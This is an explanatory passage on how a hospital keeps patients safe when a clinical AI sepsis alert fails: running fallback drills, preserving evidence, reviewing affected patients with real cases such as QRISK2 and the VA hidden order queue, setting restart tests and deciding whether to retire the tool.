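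A nurse should be able to read the written procedure in a minute or two. For sepsis, it needs to cover:

- which signs to check, such as temperature, breathing rate, blood pressure, confusion and recent laboratory results
- who checks each patient, and how often
- whom to call about a suspected case, and how soon that person must come
- where to record the check
- which other tasks can wait

The last item is easy to leave out, but without it each nurse has to decide alone what to drop, and some will drop the sepsis checks.

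The council asks for training and proof that staff can carry out the procedure, not just that they have read it. The hospital could give each nurse ten saved charts every few months and ask which patients may have sepsis. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes regular checks without AI on comparable cases. It warns that clinicians tend to use AI more for difficult patients, so heavy users may seem less skilled only because their cases are harder. With saved charts, the hospital can give everyone cases of similar difficulty.

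The council requires at least one test a year, and more for high-risk tools. A test can be a live drill or a *tabletop exercise*, in which people talk through what they would do. A tabletop exercise can show that nobody has the pharmacy's night number, but not whether a busy nurse will notice sepsis.

One live drill a year also gives staff very little practice. If a ward has 30 nurses and 5 are on duty during the drill, each nurse takes part about once every six years. Drills are good for testing the procedure, but staff need to practice on the saved charts to keep up their skills.

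The council also wants hospitals to rehearse the loss of several AI tools at once. Three nurses might be enough to replace the sepsis alerts, but the same three may also be the backup for another tool.

### An eight-hour drill for the sepsis feature

The following drill is for the invented hospital, which we assume has ten wards of 20 patients each. It runs from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. to include a change of shift. The intervals between checks are illustrations, not clinical standards.

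The designated lead turns off the sepsis alerts with the real switch, which also tests the switch. Because the alerts are working normally, turning them off for the drill could harm patients. To limit this risk, the model keeps running in silent mode, and one experienced nurse, the safety observer, sees the hidden alerts. If nobody has acted on a flagged patient within 30 minutes, the observer checks the chart and, if worried, calls the ward. In eight hours there would be about seven alerts, one of them correct, so one observer can easily follow them all.

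| Time | Who does what | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | The lead turns off the alerts. The duty manager phones the nurse in charge of each ward, the doctors on call, the rapid-response team and the laboratory | Minutes until all ten wards confirm |
| 2 to 3 p.m. | Each nurse checks all of their own patients. The nurse in charge lists the most worrying ones, about two per ward | Share of the 200 patients checked |
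| 3 p.m. | Wards report their lists to the duty manager. Hourly checks of the listed patients begin | Wards that report on time |
| 4 p.m. | Nurses repeat the hourly checks. A doctor sees any patient with suspected sepsis within 30 minutes | Time from first warning sign to doctor |
| 5 p.m. | The duty manager asks each ward what it has postponed | Late medications and other delayed work |
| 6 p.m. | Nurses check all 200 patients again and update the lists | Share checked, compared with the first round |
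| 7 p.m. | The night shift arrives, and each nurse in charge explains that the alerts are off | Share of night nurses who know this when asked at 7:30 |
| 8 p.m. | The duty manager tells one ward to manage with one nurse fewer, as if someone had gone home ill | Whether that ward keeps up its hourly checks |
| 9 p.m. | Nurses do the last hourly checks | Checks missed since the shift change |
| 10 p.m. | The lead ends the drill and tells every ward that the alerts are back | Wards that confirm |

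The lead should end the drill early if a real emergency occurs or a ward can't keep its patients safe. At 8 p.m., the nurse who steps back from the work stays on the ward, ready to help.

The checks take about 26 hours of nursing time. If the hospital brings in three extra nurses for the drill but wouldn't have them in an emergency, the drill won't show how well the fallback works with the staff actually available. Staff also shouldn't know the exact day in advance, because they would probably be more alert than usual. They will still know it is a drill once it starts, so the results are likely to look somewhat better than they would on an ordinary night.

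After the drill, reviewers compare the wards' lists with the hidden alerts and with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. They need both comparisons because the feature misses a fifth of sepsis cases even when it is working. Any patient the observer had to point out counts as missed.

One drill gives very little information about how many sepsis cases nurses catch, because only one or two patients are likely to develop sepsis in eight hours. To measure a catch rate of around 45% to within 15 percentage points, the hospital would need about 42 cases, or more than 30 drills. The hospital can get a rough figure much sooner from the saved charts, but these don't show whether a nurse with six other patients would have opened the chart in time.

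Even a rough estimate of how many sepsis cases nurses and doctors catch without the AI helps the designated lead decide when to switch off its alerts. If they caught 30% rather than the assumed 45%, the lead would need to be about 80% sure of a fault before switching off the alerts, instead of 46%.

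## Reviewing affected patients and switching back on

Switching off the recommendations protects new patients, but some patients have already had care based on bad advice. Suppose that in the running example the laboratory changed its units early on Monday, and the designated lead switched off the sepsis alerts at 2:10 a.m. on Thursday. About 12 patients developed sepsis in those three days. The faulty feature missed 6 of them, instead of the usual 2 or 3, and sent 84 false alarms. Some of these patients may need treatment within hours, so the hospital should begin a *look-back review*, a check of everyone the fault could have affected, while engineers are still repairing the feature.

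### Evidence to save before the repair

A repair can destroy the information that reviewers need. If an engineer corrects the unit settings and reruns the model, the new scores may overwrite the ones that nurses saw. The incident playbook in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's May 2026 guide therefore asks for snapshots of the data as well as the model and its logs. For the sepsis feature, staff should copy:

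- the laboratory messages exactly as they arrived, including the units
- every score and alert, with its time and the screens or phones it reached
- the model version, its threshold and the settings that translate laboratory results
- nurses' answers to the alerts, and any orders that followed
- the log of the switch-off, including when each device confirmed it

Staff should first save whatever the software deletes soonest. If a vendor runs the model, the hospital should ask the vendor the same night to keep the faulty version, because a routine update could replace it. For a language model, the hospital also needs the standing instructions, the documents the model looked up and the exact version of the underlying model. Engineers should then work only on copies of the saved material.

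### The exposure window

The *exposure window* runs from the first bad advice to the last moment when anyone could have seen it. It usually starts well before the alarm. A first estimate of the start is the day after the cumulative sum chart's total was last at zero. In the hypothetical week, that was day 4, the day the units changed. The estimate can be wrong by several days, so engineers should check it against the laboratory's change log and the first result in the new units, and use the earliest plausible date. The window ends when the last device confirms the switch-off.

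A fault can affect patients for years before it is found. British GPs use the QRISK2 calculator to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, often when deciding whether to prescribe a statin. In 2016 the software company TPP found that its SystmOne record system was passing some medical codes to the calculator incorrectly. The UK regulator of medicines and devices, the MHRA, said that scores could have been too high or too low. It estimated that the fault could have affected 35% of practices since 2009, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients' medication doses* (2016). Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* put the number of patients at up to 270,000.

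The review has to cover everyone the AI scored during the affected period, including people who have since gone home, moved to another hospital or died. A list of alerts would leave out patients who should have had an alert but didn't. Reviewers can rule out some patients quickly. For example, Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that QRISK2 scores were right if the doctor had cleared the calculator and typed in the patient's details by hand.

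### Sorting patients by possible harm

The quickest way to find the patients at risk is to run the repaired model on the saved data and compare its alerts with the original ones. The table shows this comparison for the running example, counting patients separately each day and assuming that the faulty feature sent half the alerts a working one would have.

| Group | Alert at the time | Alert from the repaired model | Patients | With sepsis |
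|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost alert | No | Yes | 30 | 3.6 |
| Extra alert | Yes | No | 60 | 0 |
| Alert both times | Yes | Yes | 30 | 6 |
| No alert either time | No | No | 480 | 2.4 |

Reviewers should begin with the 30 patients whose alerts were lost, starting with those still in hospital. About one in eight of the 30 has sepsis, compared with one in 200 of the patients who had no alert from either the faulty or the repaired model. If the repaired model isn't ready, staff can start with patients who had a high lactate but no alert, since the unit change made a high lactate look harmless.

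The 60 patients with extra alerts come next. They didn't have sepsis, but some may still be taking antibiotics they don't need, or may have been given fluids their kidneys couldn't handle.

Staff can search the records of the 480 patients without an alert for signs of a missed case, such as a late course of antibiotics, a move to intensive care or a death, and read only the charts with those signs. A working feature would have missed these 2.4 cases too, but the patients still need treatment.

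A review of lost medical orders suggests how long this work might take. Between October 2020 and June 2021, a new record system at a US veterans' hospital sent more than 11,000 orders to a queue that staff couldn't see, while showing doctors that the orders had gone through. No AI was involved. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022), clinicians spent over 400 hours on a first review of 1,286 orders, or about 19 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing the 30 lost alerts would take about 10 hours, and reviewing the 480 patients without an alert would take about 150 hours.

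Doctors then spent almost 56 hours on a second review of some of the orders, and hospital staff spent an estimated 597 hours completing the work. The reviewers found 149 cases of harm and graded 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless man at risk of suicide never got his follow-up psychiatric appointment. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand and had to go into hospital.

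Doctors can find it hard to decide whether an error changed a patient's care. In Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016), the GP Grant Ingrams said doctors had to work out whether the change in score was significant and whether they would have made a different decision at the time. TPP gave practices newly calculated scores for four priority groups of patients. But NHS England (2017) pointed out that everyone's risk would have changed anyway, partly because they were older. A current score helps a doctor decide what the patient needs now. To judge whether the error caused harm, reviewers have to recalculate the score from the data available at the time.

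### Whom to tell

The hospital should tell patients about the fault if it may have harmed them, if their treatment needs to change, or if they should watch for symptoms. A patient who went home after an alert was lost needs a phone call that day. It's less clear whether to contact someone whose false alarm led only to an extra blood test. A letter might worry them for no benefit, but they should get a full answer if they ask.

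NHS England wanted patients with wrong QRISK2 scores to learn their updated risk and have a chance to change their treatment plan. The MHRA advised patients to keep taking their prescribed medicines in the meantime, which was sensible because someone who hears that a calculator was wrong might stop taking a statin they need.

Vendors may leave the review of affected patients to clinicians. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) describes a Philips service for patients wearing heart monitors that failed to pass some abnormal rhythms to a technician from July 2022 to July 2024 because an analysis step was off. Philips wrote to its 41,282 customers in December 2024. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, clinicians could ask Philips to reprocess the data for all, some or none of their patients and send a report of what had changed. Philips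 did not contact patients itself. The FDA knew of 109 injuries and two deaths linked to the fault.

Clinicians know the patients and can explain what a result means, so it makes sense for them to contact those affected. But the hospital has to assign each patient to a particular person, or some patients will hear from nobody. It should also tell the GPs of patients who have gone home, and make any legally required reports.

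### Conditions for a restart

The council's two guides set different but compatible conditions for returning an AI system to use.

| Condition | Guide | For the sepsis feature |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have found and fixed the cause | May | The software reads the unit sent with each result |
| The model passes its original tests and a test on data typical of the incident period | May | It gives correct scores with both old and new units |
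| Clinicians have checked whether patients need follow-up | May | Reviewers have at least finished with the lost alerts |
| The hospital has reassessed the tool's risk and recorded the lessons | May | The laboratory now warns IT before it changes units |
| Data are intact, and security and privacy controls work | April | The repair hasn't reset anyone's access |
| The hospital has defined the "all-clear" and monitors more closely during recovery | April | Someone checks the alerts every day |

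The test on incident data is the most useful of these, because the faulty model would pass its original tests, which use records in the old unit. The original tests are still worth repeating, since a careless repair might convert every creatinine value, including those already in the old unit.

Finding the cause also shows what kind of repair is needed. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, tells developers to look for the precise cause before refining a model, then repeat every pre-launch test. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after an investigation rather than an automatic response. In the running example, retraining would be a mistake because nothing is wrong with what the model learned.

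### Why rollback is difficult

A hospital might try to meet these conditions by returning to an older version, but Lee and colleagues warn that the links between an AI and the record system may make this hard to do quickly. The old version may rely on drug codes or data fields that the hospital has since replaced. In Boston, for example, restoring an alert from before amiodarone's code changed would have brought back the fault.

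Other programs can also depend on the newer version. A staffing program that treats 0.6 as high risk will misread every score from the old model if that model used a different scale. A flowsheet that mixes scores from both versions may show a patient improving when only the model has changed. The vendor may also have stopped running the old version, or the language model it was built on may no longer exist.

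The council's April guide adds that engineers can't easily reverse corrupted training data or accumulated drift. It allows a shorter set of tests after a rollback if staff run them in the current environment. To make rollbacks easier, a hospital should store each model with its threshold, unit settings and connections to other programs, and practise restoring the whole set.

### Testing in silent mode

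After the repaired model passes its tests on saved data, it should run in silent mode on live patients, with its output hidden from clinicians. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used silent mode. The team later reviewed the hidden output and used the findings to choose the AI's settings and prepare its safety case.

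A silent period also gives a cleaner measure of sensitivity than normal use does, because hidden alerts can't affect the diagnoses. Reviewers will overestimate the model's sensitivity if they look for sepsis only in the patients it flagged. A silent period won't show how nurses respond to the alerts.

Such a test has no standard design. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals use and oversee AI, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in silent trials and no formal guidance. The recovery conditions in the council's guides also set no minimum number of cases, so each hospital has to calculate its own.

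### How many sepsis cases are enough

Suppose the hospital wants to show that the repaired feature's sensitivity is above 70%, and it observes 80%. The number of cases needed for 95% confidence is roughly:

n = 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 44

Here 0.1 is the gap between 80% and 70%, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors for one-sided 95% confidence. At 4 cases a day, 44 cases take 11 days.

This plan has a flaw. A feature with a true sensitivity of 80% will score below 80% about half the time, just by bad luck, so a sound repair would fail about half of these tests. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the hospital needs more cases:

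n = (1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 119

That takes 30 days, and the feature passes if it catches at least 92 of the 119. The second formula is safer because it sets the pass mark using the larger random variation expected at 70%. With it, even the simpler plan would need 57 cases rather than 44.

The result depends mainly on the passing threshold the hospital sets. In the table, a feature with a true sensitivity of 80% again has an 80% chance of passing.

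| Sensitivity the feature must exceed | Cases needed | Days at 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 |
| 60% | 33 | 8 |
| 70% | 119 | 30 |
| 75% | 441 | 110 |

If reviewers take two weeks to confirm each diagnosis, the 30-day test takes 44 days.

### Hospitals with few cases

A small hospital with one sepsis case a week would need more than two years to collect 119 cases. It could instead require the feature to catch nine cases in a row. A feature with 70% sensitivity would pass that test only 4% of the time, but a well-repaired feature with 80% sensitivity would usually fail too, passing only 13% of the time.

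Engineers can test some repairs without new sepsis cases. If the only fault was a change in laboratory units, they can convert the results in old records to the new units and run the records through the repaired software. Each patient's score should match the original, apart from rounding. At 200 patients a day, a week of records provides 1,400 comparisons. These are much stronger evidence than a handful of sepsis cases that the software works as it did before, but they can't show that a retrained model is accurate.

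The hospital can test a retrained model on stored cases with confirmed diagnoses, or combine its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version. Combining results works less well if the hospitals have different patients or laboratory systems. A small hospital should still run the model silently for a few days to check its own data feed.

### How long to wait

Everyone may want the tool back quickly, because nurses are doing extra checks, managers are paying for them, and the vendor wants its product in use. That pressure can lead people to declare a problem solved too early. In June 2022, the official in charge of the veterans' record system told inspectors that work on the hidden queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average. The VA Office of Inspector General had checked that morning and found 522. A hospital should agree on its restart test before it sees the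 results, and the second approver should look at the live data.

A long pause also harms patients. If the repaired feature works, each day without it loses 0.83 true-case equivalents. Waiting 44 days for the full test would lose about 37, and clinicians would miss about 62 more sepsis cases than with the alerts.

Suppose instead that the hospital compares scores on old records, runs the feature silently for four days and then restarts it. The wait loses only about 3.3 true-case equivalents. If there is a 10% chance that the repair has failed, and the alert chart would take three days to show a failure, the expected loss from a failed repair is about 0.3. The hospital can keep collecting cases after the restart, although the alerts will then affect some of the diagnoses.

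The shorter wait is better for this feature, because engineers understand the fault and staff would soon notice if it came back. A longer pause makes sense if nobody has found the cause, if an attacker may still have access, or if the tool could recommend a fatal dose. In those cases a failed repair could do far more harm than a few more weeks without the tool.

### One ward, then all

The next step is to turn the alerts on for one ward. A ward of 20 patients will get about two alerts a day and one sepsis case every two or three days, far too few to measure sensitivity. This step checks that alerts reach the right phones, that nurses know what to do with them and that the charts still load. Two days should be enough. Each extra day leaves the other nine wards without alerts and loses about 0.75 true-case equivalents.

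The hospital should restart the alerts on a weekday morning, when the technical owner is available. Before then, staff need to clear old messages from the queue and cancel any muting left over from the false alarms. Otherwise the ward might get three days of outdated alerts at once, or none for patients who need them.

Nurses should continue the manual checks until their ward confirms that alerts are arriving. The message announcing the restart should explain what went wrong, what has changed and how to report a problem. For the first month, the lead could treat the alert chart's warning limit as its stop limit. This would cause more false alarms, but faults are more likely just after a repair.

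### The effect of repeated switching

If the alerts are switched off and on several times, staff may stop trusting them even when they work. There is little direct evidence for this. A GP told Pulse during the QRISK2 problem that patients and then doctors lose confidence in an inaccurate tool, but that was one person's opinion about a single fault.

Even a moderate loss of trust could cancel the benefit of the repair. Under the running example's original assumptions, if nurses ignored more than about 36% of alerts at random, the working feature would do less good than having no alerts. Restarting once after a thorough repair is therefore better than restarting three times in the hope that the problem is fixed. The hospital could also decide in advance to review whether to keep the tool if the same cause leads to a second switch-off within a year.

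### When to retire the tool

A hospital should consider retiring a tool if nobody can find the cause of the fault, if the repair keeps failing, or if clinicians do about as well without it. The pause is a rare chance to measure the last of these. In the running example, the working feature has no advantage if clinicians without alerts catch about 66% of sepsis cases, rather than the assumed 45%, while still starting only 6 unnecessary work-ups a day. A month without alerts would provide about 120 sepsis cases to check. If extra nurses helped during the pause, the comparison must include their cost.

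The council's April guide asks hospitals to consider another vendor, a tool of their own or a non-AI method, and to record why they chose to replace or drop the system. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited evidence on how organisations retire models in practice, so hospitals have little research to guide this decision.

To retire the tool, staff have to disconnect it from the record system, cancel its passwords and keys, and remove its score from protocols and other programs. The April guide also calls for the vendor to destroy the hospital's data, including any model that contains it. The hospital should first finish the look-back review and secure its own copy of the evidence, since a patient may ask years later why nobody noticed that they had sepsis.
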